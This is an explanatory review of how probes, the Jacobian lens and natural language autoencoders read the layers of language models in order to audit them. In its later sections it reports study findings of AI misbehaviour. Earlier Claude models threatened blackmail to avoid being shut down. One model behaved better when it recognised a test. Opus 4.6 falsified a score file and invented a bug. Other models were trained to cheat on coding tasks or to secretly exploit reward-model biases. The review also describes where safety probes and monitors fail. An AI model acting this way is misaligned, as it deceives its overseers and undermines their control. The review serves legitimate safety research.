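The two probes detect different things, so choosing between them by AUROC would be a mistake. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice gave harmful replies but always chose the description of an aligned AI over that of a misaligned one. The directions for harmful behaviour and self-description were almost at right angles, and neither probe could reliably detect what the other was trained to detect. A self-description probe at layer 8 could therefore have a very high AUROC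 and still miss a harmful model.

### Combining layers

Jiao and colleagues' main system, SIREN, uses all the layers at once. It first trains a probe at each layer with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. It then gives each layer a weight based on the probe's F1 score on validation data:

layer weight = (layer's F1 − lowest F1) / (highest F1 − lowest F1)

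If three layers score 70, 75 and 79, their weights are 0, 0.56 and 1. SIREN multiplies each selected activation by its layer's weight, joins the results into one list and passes it to a small neural network. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN reached an average F1 of 86.7, about 8 points above the best single-layer probes and 3 points above the guard model.

Combining layers may not account for all of the 8 points, because the single-layer probes were linear, while SIREN's final network can also learn nonlinear patterns. Training the same network on one layer at a time would show how much each change contributes.

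The choice of layer also mattered less once SIREN used all of them. On two smaller models, treating every layer equally gave average F1 scores of 84.3 and 84.4, compared with 85.6 and 85.7 for the weighted version. The improvement from weighting was much smaller than the gap between SIREN and a single-layer probe.

Neighbouring layers add less to a probe. In the Qwen3 study of reasoning failures, extending a probe from two layers to three improved its AUROC by less than the margin of error. We would expect this because the residual stream is nearly the same from one layer to the next. Layers that are far apart are more likely to hold different information.

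Developers of commercial models have reached production with similar methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) places them among cheap misuse classifiers, which reuse activations that the model has already computed instead of sending the full text through another model. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe probes that detect harmful exchanges while Claude is still writing. Such a probe can read a single layer or join the activations from several. In simplified form, the version for several layers calculates

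score = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + b

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations at two layers, w₁ and w₂ are lists of weights, and b is a constant. This amounts to one linear probe per layer, with all of them trained together and their scores added.

### Different models behind the same refusals

All of these probes look for something that also appears in the text, such as a harmful request or reply. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two models that refuse equally well can still differ internally. The researchers trained two copies of each of three sizes of Qwen1.5. One copy received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learned to comply with 1,000 harmful requests, then received the same safety training. Afterwards, standard attacks almost never succeeded against either copy.

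The researchers read the layers with a Jacobian lens, which corrects for the average effect of the remaining layers and then lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. They took the top 20 words at four points in each reply. A language model that was not told which copy the words came from counted those that named a harmful goal or a way to achieve it.

A model has to understand a harmful request in order to refuse it, so words such as "phishing" may well appear in the list and are not alarming in themselves. The relevant result is how many more dangerous words per list the copy with the harmful history had than the other copy. This difference was close to zero at the first layer and grew with depth. It peaked at 0.255 near the midpoint of the 4-billion-parameter model, and closer to the output in the other two sizes. Averaged over 45–90% depth, the difference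 in the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.106, or roughly one extra word in every nine lists.

This difference is small, and its size depends on the lens. In one training run of that model, it was 0.121 with a separate lens for each copy and 0.302 with a shared lens based on the original model. The logit lens, which skips the correction, gave 0.052. In the smallest model, the logit lens showed no difference in the expected direction. As with Claude's early layers, the value at the first layer could also be near zero because the readout failed.

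Yang and colleagues then trained both copies on harmful examples. At all three sizes, attacks began to succeed sooner against the copy with the harmful history. This supports the idea that the copies differed despite their identical refusals, but it doesn't prove that the words in the readout caused the difference.

### Why the best layer changes

The table lists the best layers for the probes that target a single property. "High stakes" appears twice because its best layer differed between models.

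| Property | Model | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 80 | 27.5% |
| Deception | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 32 | 37.5% |
| High stakes | 80-layer model | 31 of 80 | 39% |
| High stakes | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 of 32 | 62.5% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 59% |
| Reasoning failures | Qwen3-4B and 8B | 23 of 36 | 64% |
| Harmful replies | Qwen 2.5 32B, misaligned versions | 32–48 of 64 | 50–75% |

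Most of the entries lie between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network. This range is a reasonable place to start a search, but it is wide, covering half the network.

The best layer for a deception probe depends on the kind of deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes at 20% and 66% of network depth. The later layer was usually better for lies in which a model misrepresents itself, and the earlier layer for lies told under pressure from a harmful request. The study suggests that the second group is confounded with refusal and with signs of danger in the prompt, which probes could detect in early layers. If so, the early probe may detect the dangerous context rather than the lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) chose layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B after testing only layers 20, 25 and 31, so an earlier layer might have worked better for some kinds of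 deception.

The language of the prompt matters too. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each layer affects refusals in 18 languages. They did this without a probe, by making one layer's contribution slightly stronger, then slightly weaker, and counting the safe replies to 2,000 harmful requests per language. If a model gives 1,700 safe replies with the stronger layer and 1,500 with the weaker one, that layer's sensitivity is 200.

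In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 was important in many languages. Japanese and Korean had further peaks at layers 12 to 14, and Dutch at layers 18, 19 and 29. Some of these peaks may be noise, because several layers often had similar scores, but layer 8 falls within the block where Bajwa and Poesio's steering for high stakes worked best in the same model. The two studies used different interventions, but both suggest that changes about a quarter of the way through the network have a large effect on how this model handles danger.

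Li and colleagues used the layers to remove training examples that would weaken a model's safety. Their filter combined one layer shared by all languages with others specific to each language. In three of four models, it reduced harmful replies after training more than a filter based on one layer did, and by 4 to 11 percentage points relative to random filtering. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, it made almost no difference.

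A change in the kind of text can reduce a probe's performance more than a change of language. Bajwa and Poesio's logistic-regression probe for high stakes had an AUROC of 0.993 on new examples like those in its training data, but 0.774 on real conversations. The drop looks worse at a practical threshold. With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes cases, the probe detected 86% of high-stakes cases in the new examples but only 5% in the real conversations. The researchers kept the layer fixed, so the failure could come from the layer, the direction or both.

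Deception probes had a similar problem. The best probe scored 0.992 when the test examples, like the training examples, differed only in their instructions, but the best score was 0.706 when the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed. Apollo's probe reached 0.964 on the second test with the 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio think model size explains the gap, but the two probes also used different layers.

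A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies deception in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception on three models. In one test, the instructions required an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that had learned to detect disobedience would flag the correct answer. A second test made the false answer more likely than the true one, and a third gave the model a character who believed something false. All eight probes failed at least one test.

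Cross-validation is a less reliable way to find the right layer if every deceptive example follows an instruction to deceive, because it will favour the layer where that instruction is easiest to detect. The validation examples have the same flaw as the training examples, so the score doesn't reflect it. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data have this structure, so their perfect AUROC at layer 12 may show only where the model represents the instruction.

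Models can also be misaligned without being deceptive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that probes for deception often missed harmful aims that a model regards as justified, although the detection rate varied between layers.

### Choosing the layer on the test data

Some studies test a probe at every layer and report the highest test score, which makes the probe look better than it is. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 at all 32 layers, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.02, which is typical for a test set with 250 examples of each kind. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would be about 0.84 on average. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, so the real effect is smaller. If the 32 layers behaved like five independent ones, the highest score would still average about 0.82. In both cases, the position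 of the peak would be random, but someone looking at a graph of the scores could easily think that layer was special.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in networks that process recordings of brain activity, across 36 combinations of model, benchmark and starting weights. When the researchers chose the layer on separate validation data, the reported peak fell by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, a middle layer had seemed to beat the output but was clearly worse when chosen this way. A middle layer kept a real advantage in 11 combinations. The largest of these advantages also appeared in a version with random weights, so it came from the architecture, not training. The exact figures may not apply to language models, but the selection problem is the same.

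*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) uses a better procedure. It chose each probe's layer by AUROC on validation questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and tested the probe on two other collections without retraining it. The selection rule also required a significant result on the TriviaQA test questions, so only the scores on the other two collections are fully independent of the choice of layer.

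A deployed monitor may also have to use one layer for every kind of text. In its main results, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) chooses the layer separately for each style of medical writing, based on the layer's score on the same facts used for testing. When the study chose the layer using only textbook-style validation examples, the average gap in AUROC between textbook wording and other wording was larger, at 0.160. That figure is closer to what an auditor could expect in practice, since the style of future prompts is unknown when the monitor goes into use.

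## Claude Sonnet 4.5 read layer by layer with the Jacobian lens

A lens turns an activation into a list of words, so it doesn't need researchers to choose and label a property in advance, as a probe does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its first layer to its last. They found abstract, unspoken concepts in a wide middle band of layers. Before this band the lists were mostly noise, and after it they mainly showed the next word. It is still unclear whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them.

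### Correcting for the remaining layers

The logit lens is unreliable in early layers because directions can change meaning between layers. A middle layer may store "spider" along one direction, and later layers may move it to another. Few such changes remain near the end of the network.

The J-lens estimates what the remaining layers will do. If one coordinate of an activation changes slightly, each coordinate of the final residual stream changes by some amount, and the matrix of all these effects is called the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many texts:

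J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. The readout at layer l is then

readout = softmax(W × norm(J(l) × h(l)))

where W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J(l) were the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

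An invented example with two coordinates shows the difference. Suppose the output step scores "spider" by the first coordinate and "ant" by the second, and the activation at a middle layer is (0.2, 1). The table leaves out the rescaling and the softmax.

| | Assumed or actual effect on (x, y) | Result for (0.2, 1) | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (x, y) | (0.2, 1) | ant |
| Remaining layers, text 1 | (y, x + 0.8y) | (1, 1) | tie |
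| Remaining layers, text 2 | (y, x − 0.8y) | (1, −0.6) | spider |
| J-lens, average of both texts | (y, x) | (1, 0.2) | spider |

In both texts, the remaining layers move the second coordinate into the first, so averaging preserves this effect. The effect of 0.8y has opposite signs in the two texts, so it cancels out. The J-lens therefore shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, but not how the model uses it in one particular text.

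Averaging can also remove information that the model uses. If the remaining layers turned (x, y) into (y, x) in one text and into (−y, −x) in the other, the average would be zero, and the lens would show nothing for any activation at that layer.

Most of the J-lens's measured improvement over the logit lens came from including later tokens in the average, which lets it pick up words that the model might say later. For example, a model that reads "Michael Jordan" may recall basketball immediately, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

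The tuned lens, an older method, also corrects for the remaining layers, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip intermediate steps. On a question with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens listed "red" from layer 38 on their scale of 0 to 100, while the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it produced only fragments of words. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered more of those concepts than either alternative.

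### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by relative depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network. They place the middle band between about layers 38 and 92, based on several measurements of the lens.

| Measurement | Early band | Middle band | Late band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers | Similar to one another | Similar to one another | Similar to one another |
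| Kurtosis of the word scores | Near zero | High | Falling |
| Persistence of the top word across tokens | Near chance | High | Falling towards chance |
| Match with the predicted next token | Mostly near zero | Rising slowly | Rising steeply |

The similarity measure compares how the lens arranges words at two layers. If the direction for "cat" is close to the one for "dog" and far from the one for "Tuesday" at both layers, the layers count as similar, even if all the directions have rotated together. Kurtosis is high when a few words score far above the rest and near zero when the scores look like random variation. Persistence measures whether the top-scoring word stays the same over several tokens, as a topic would, whereas a prediction of the next word usually changes with every token.

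In one prompt, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange", "fruit" and "thinking" in the middle layers and "edly", the rest of the word, in the last layers. The output did not mention fruit.

Concepts in the middle band can also affect the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

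The boundaries between bands are approximate. The 25 measured layers are evenly spaced, about four percentage points of depth apart, so the middle band could begin anywhere between 33% and 38%. The late band contains only the last two measured layers. Gurnee and colleagues say that skipping layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that they placed the late boundary partly after seeing the results.

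The middle band is also far from uniform. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list at about layer 71, and 42 followed about eight percentage points later. The answer, 49, came first only in the final layers. To check this order without the lens, the researchers changed each intermediate result by adding the difference between the average activations for two of its values. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, and changing 42 altered it only around layer 79. As in Othello-GPT, an edit can come too late because the model has already used the value.

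The same concept can have different roles at different depths. In another test, a sentence implied a country, such as France, by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Removing the "France" direction at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France", whatever the question. Removing it at layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's ability to name France, but when the question asked for a country the sentence was not describing, the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often. The middle band therefore seems to help the model avoid a word in its early part and say one in its later part.

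### Mixing two countries

Every measurement in the table depends on the lens, so a lens that failed in early layers could create the first boundary by itself. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the boundary with ambiguous inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. At each layer, they measured where the resulting activation h lay between the activations for the two countries on their own:

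share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 if the activation matches country B and 1 if it matches country A. For a mixture of 40% France (A) and 60% China (B), the share would be 0.4 at a layer that passes on the mixture unchanged and close to 0 at a layer that has resolved it to China.

Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the share in early layers was roughly proportional to the mixture. From layer 38 onwards, the share was usually close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly as the mixture changed. The calculation does not use the J-lens, so it is good evidence that the model's processing changes around this depth.

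The change is gradual, starting well before layer 38 and ending soon after it. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much the mixture had to change for the share to rise from 10% to 90%. This would be 80 percentage points if the share followed the mixture exactly, and less if the switch were more abrupt. The value fell steeply between layers 21 and 42.

When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers. For the most ambiguous mixtures of countries, no country's name appeared until layer 38. The experiment does not show that early layers are empty, because a layer can represent France clearly when it receives France alone and still pass on a mixture unchanged.

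### Why early layers may look empty

Gurnee and colleagues found that in early layers, the lens's directions for different words lie mostly within a small part of the residual stream. Words with nearly the same direction are hard to tell apart. The directions spread out at about the same depth as the middle band begins. The early crowding could come from a failure of the lens's averaging, or early layers may really have few consistent ways of influencing which words the model says.

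A lens can miss a concept that is present. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that sends its activations through the same 48 layers four times. One prompt asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, so the model had to infer Italy without seeing its name. Separate checks found Italy in both the second and third loops, but it no longer appeared in the lens readout when the researchers used an averaged Jacobian to carry the activation from one loop to the next.

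A lens targeting Ouro's final output listed punctuation throughout the first three loops. Wang and Reid found meaningful words from the second loop onwards when they used a separate lens targeting the end of each loop. They attribute the first lens's failure to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of every loop to be readable as a prediction. The next loop then converts this state back into another format, and an averaged linear map cannot capture that conversion.

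Claude's early layers may not have the same problem, since an ordinary transformer has no such loop boundaries, but distance weakens the lens in ordinary models too. In Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 separate layers, the averaged map across 39 layers was so weak that its top word matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time, yet it still carried the concept of Italy to the target. A weak lens can therefore preserve some concepts, which makes both blank and successful readouts harder to interpret.

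One way to test Claude would be to map its early activations to layer 38 and then apply that layer's lens. If readable concepts appeared, distance from the output would be a likely cause of the noise. Wang and Reid found that unevenly spaced targets can create false trends across depth, so the comparison would need care. A layer close to its target may look richer just because the mapping spans fewer layers.

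Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction of length 1, they write its strength in the lens as a product:

strength = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The first factor, a, is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The factor ρ_τ measures how steady this effect is across later tokens, and ρ_c measures how similar it is in different texts. Both range from 0 to 1. The values below are invented.

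| Direction | Average effect | Steadiness across tokens | Consistency across texts | Strength in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a passage | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| Grammatical role of a word | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The grammatical direction has twice the effect on the final layer but just over a third of the strength in the lens. In four open language models, however, Ostrow and colleagues found that the leading J-lens directions had larger, steadier and more consistent effects than random directions.

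This could explain part of why the lens finds little in early layers. Their activations pass through more layers that respond to the surrounding text, so their effects may be less consistent and cancel in the average. Early layers also represent more word forms and grammar, which change quickly from token to token. The theory does not establish that this happens in Claude, but Ostrow and colleagues propose versions of the lens that favour rapidly changing effects, which could be used to test it.

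The lens is biased toward steady effects, so we should expect some words to persist in its lists. But this bias applies at every layer, so it does not by itself explain why persistence rises at the start of the middle band and falls at its end.

### Earlier stages and a second model

In 2024, before the J-lens existed, Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark proposed that transformers work in four stages, after deleting and swapping layers in several language models. Early layers join tokens into larger units, the next layers build features, later layers combine these features into predictions, and the last layers sharpen the final choice. The first and last stages fit Claude's early and late bands fairly well, while the middle two would both fall within its middle band.

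The methods measure different things, so the match does not mean that the boundaries are the same. Deleting a layer shows how much the model depends on it, while the J-lens shows which words the layer's activations favour. Csordás and colleagues, who also skipped layers, found the main change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, later than the start of Claude's middle band. Llama might still have readable concepts before its layers stop having large effects on later tokens.

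*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a partial replication in Qwen 3.6 27B. The similarity measurement again produced blocks of layers, but they were less distinct. The middle looked more like two or three overlapping bands, making four or five in total. Three bands may therefore be a useful description of Claude but not a general rule.

Other results from Claude were also weaker in Qwen. Swapping directions had a small positive effect on what Qwen reported, and the lens recovered intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos. The lens did not reproduce the results for planned rhymes or arithmetic. The reviewer suggests that experimental mistakes or Qwen's lower ability could explain these failures.

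For two-step factual questions, swapping the answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Some successful swaps might therefore have worked because the directions for concepts like "France" and "Paris" overlap so much that changing the country also changes the capital directly, without a separate reasoning step. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, though, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17 percentage points of depth. The reviewer considers this good evidence that Claude works out the intermediate concept first, and accepts the main claim that the model has a kind of working memory for such concepts.

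The replication also found that, on ambiguous sentences, Qwen's lens often listed Chinese tokens for "what does it mean", followed shortly by words such as "poem". An English vocabulary might hide this pattern. Steering against the listed tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. The result is preliminary, and the review does not rule out that the steering simply disrupted the model. But it shows how much a readout depends on which concepts have a single token.

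### A small but influential part

In Claude's middle band, about 25 word directions are typically active at once, more than expected by chance. Together they explain less than 10% of the variation in the activations, after allowing for what random directions would explain. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a small number of word directions can reproduce.

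Several directions can belong to one idea, so the number 25 is not a count of separate thoughts. After the model had read a few names in a list of 80 animals, most of the 80 appeared in the readout, including names it had not reached yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had already read were present at a time across the whole middle band, and one or two at a single layer.

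The J-space also influences the model's answers far more than its share of the variance suggests. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space, which had 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then used each part, scaled to the same size, to try to change which item the model said it had been thinking of. The intended item reached the top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the rest. This is consistent with a proof by Ostrow and colleagues that the strength of a direction in the lens does not determine how much variance it explains.

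Much of what Claude does bypasses the J-space, however. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model changed its answer to "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

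In that case the lens still listed "Spanish", although the model did not depend on it to continue the text. In another case, the lens showed no numbers while Claude continued a text with line breaks at the right width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. When Claude was asked for the count, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them all internally.

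These results limit what an auditor can conclude from a clean readout, even in the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so practised that it bypasses the J-space, as writing Spanish does. A plan could also be hard to recognise because no single token names it. For example, the standard lens can show "black" as the start of "blackmail", but it has no direction for the whole word.

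### Recognition of being tested

In one audit scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The J-lens listed "leverage" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. It also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To find out whether this apparent recognition of a test affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words throughout the middle band. They then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

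| | Normal model | Recognition directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model stated that it was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Blackmail attempts | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The model therefore seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised the test, but it still refused in 93% of the runs without these directions, usually on ethical grounds.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that the experiment is confounded because removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake" in its reasoning. The missing words could change its later decision even if its silent recognition of the test had no direct effect. On this view, banning the words from the output might have had a similar result.

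The normal runs provide some evidence against this explanation. In about 52 of them (29%), the model never said it was being tested, and it attempted blackmail in none of those 52. If its true blackmail rate in such runs were 7%, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 independent runs would be about 2%. However, the runs were not fully independent, because they came from only six prompts, and the runs in which the model didn't mention being tested may have differed in other ways. Banning the words without changing the activations would be a more direct test.

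Gurnee and colleagues also tried to measure recognition of tests more generally. Their score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description, on audit transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. The score separated positions that the autoencoders flagged as silent recognition of a test from unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853.

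An AUROC of 0.853 is a substantial association, but the score would not make a good alarm by itself. The other method flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions (one in 475), so most alarms would probably be false at any threshold that caught a large share of the flagged positions. The flags may also be wrong. The reviewer thinks agreement between the two methods gives some support to both, but notes that they could share errors because both may rely on how the model arranges words internally.

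As expected, the average score fell in all 11 sets of prompts when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, and the drop was statistically significant in eight. Steering the model towards or away from recognising a test also moved the score in the expected direction in all six sets tested. These results suggest that the score tracks something related to tests, although a story or a discussion of simulations could also raise it.

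### Deception in other audits

The lens has also shown signs of deception that were absent from the model's text. In an audit, Opus 4.6 was given the task of improving a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and turned to inventing one. The lens listed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception.

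These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the lens would miss such behaviour or detect it where it is absent. Gurnee and colleagues ran a more systematic test on four versions of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens's output at the start of each reply.

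The normal version showed almost none of these words. They were already common in a version trained only on documents about cheating, before it received any rewards for cheating. They became more common after reinforcement learning on coding tasks and less common after safety training, but did not disappear. On prompts that did not involve coding, the lens showed no signal in any version. This matches where the model was misaligned, but it means an auditor would have to choose the right prompts.

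The reviewer is not very impressed by this result, because such misalignment probably has a strong direction that other methods could find easily. Training a model on a narrow behaviour may also make it represent that behaviour more often than a naturally misaligned model would. The reviewer is more impressed when the lens suggests an explanation that a person might not have considered. In one audit, Opus 4.5 received false search results and ignored them. The lens listed "injection" and "fake", which suggested that the model saw the results as an attempt to manipulate it.

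Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an AI agent that audits transcripts. The agent had to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. It could see the lens's top 25 words at any token, but only at layer 71. In four of the transcripts, it scored about as well as an agent that used natural language autoencoders. It did worse in the other two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9 on a ten-point scale.

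The comparison favours the autoencoders, because the researchers had used them to establish the correct answers. In one of the weaker cases, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoders, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The J-lens listed no specifically Russian words at those earlier tokens. Either the lens missed this information at layer 71, or the autoencoders described something the model did not represent.

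## A model with a hidden objective, read at two depths

In the audits of Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the J-lens could read only layer 71. Each natural language autoencoder is similarly limited to the single layer it was trained for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested these autoencoders on a model whose hidden objective was already known. An autoencoder just before the model's midpoint produced explanations that mentioned the objective. At two-thirds depth, the explanations mentioned odd behaviours that result from the objective, but not the objective itself.

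### The test model

The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in earlier work as a challenge for auditors. Its objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If a reward model has a bias, such as giving long answers higher scores, a language model can raise its score by exploiting the bias instead of answering better.

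The model learned its objective in two stages. It first trained on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that found 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some of these biases are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers and to conceal this.

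Someone who only talks to the model may notice chocolate in a strange recipe or a request for a tip, but these look like unrelated quirks. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that both occur because the model has learned about reward-model biases and is exploiting them, which is hard to do from its answers alone. Anthropic reports that attempts to expose the objective of a replication of the model without access to its internals failed.

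### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of the input vector for one token and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss:

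loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the explanation as input and the real activation as the target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is text and the error cannot be backpropagated through it. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

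Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe the information a language model would need to predict the next words. Before starting reinforcement learning, they trained both parts on pairs of these descriptions and the matching activations.

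They report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. The table shows an invented case with two activations, whose mean is (0.5, 0.5).

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
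|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The variance explained is 1 − 0.14 / 0.50 = 0.72, or 72%. The real autoencoders typically explained 30–40% of the variance after the preparation and 60–80% at the end of training, which left 20–40% unexplained.

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code, but there was little sign of one. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French only slightly lowered the variance explained, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on their ordinary meaning.

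### The objective and its symptoms

For the audit, the researchers trained an autoencoder on generic text that contained none of the invented documents. They then gave the model nine prompts. Some asked directly about a hidden goal, and others, such as a request for an omelette recipe, were likely to trigger a quirk. The researchers read the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

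Explanations from the autoencoder just before the network's midpoint mentioned reward-model biases more often as training went on, apart from an unexplained spike halfway through. Some named the Oxford study, even when the prompt had nothing to do with a quirk. Explanations from autoencoders at two-thirds depth often mentioned particular biases but never connected them to reward models.

This matches earlier work on the same model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported a feature for reward-model biases just before the model's midpoint and none at later layers. The results agree at the earlier layer partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose that layer based on the earlier finding. The gap at later layers is more informative because it appeared with two different methods.

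The model may use the general idea of a reward-model bias to select a behaviour, and by two-thirds depth be working mainly on that behaviour. But the objective could still be present there. The verbaliser's explanations are short, and training favours whatever helps most with reconstruction, so it may leave out something that accounts for little of the variance. Probing for the objective at both depths would help to show whether it is absent at two-thirds depth or just left out of the explanation.

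The verbaliser could also be a source of error. It started as a copy of the hidden-objective model, so it had already learned the content of the invented documents and might have mentioned the Oxford study from that training alone. The difference between layers is some evidence against this. If the later autoencoders started from the same copy, they had learned the same content, yet they did not mention reward models. In that case, the verbaliser's output must have depended on the activations it received.

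An auditor could easily have picked the later layer. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. An outside reproduction, *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, follows the same convention and reads layer 18 of 28. An auditor who did the same with the hidden-objective model would have seen accurate explanations about chocolate and other quirks, with no indication that the explanations left out a common cause.

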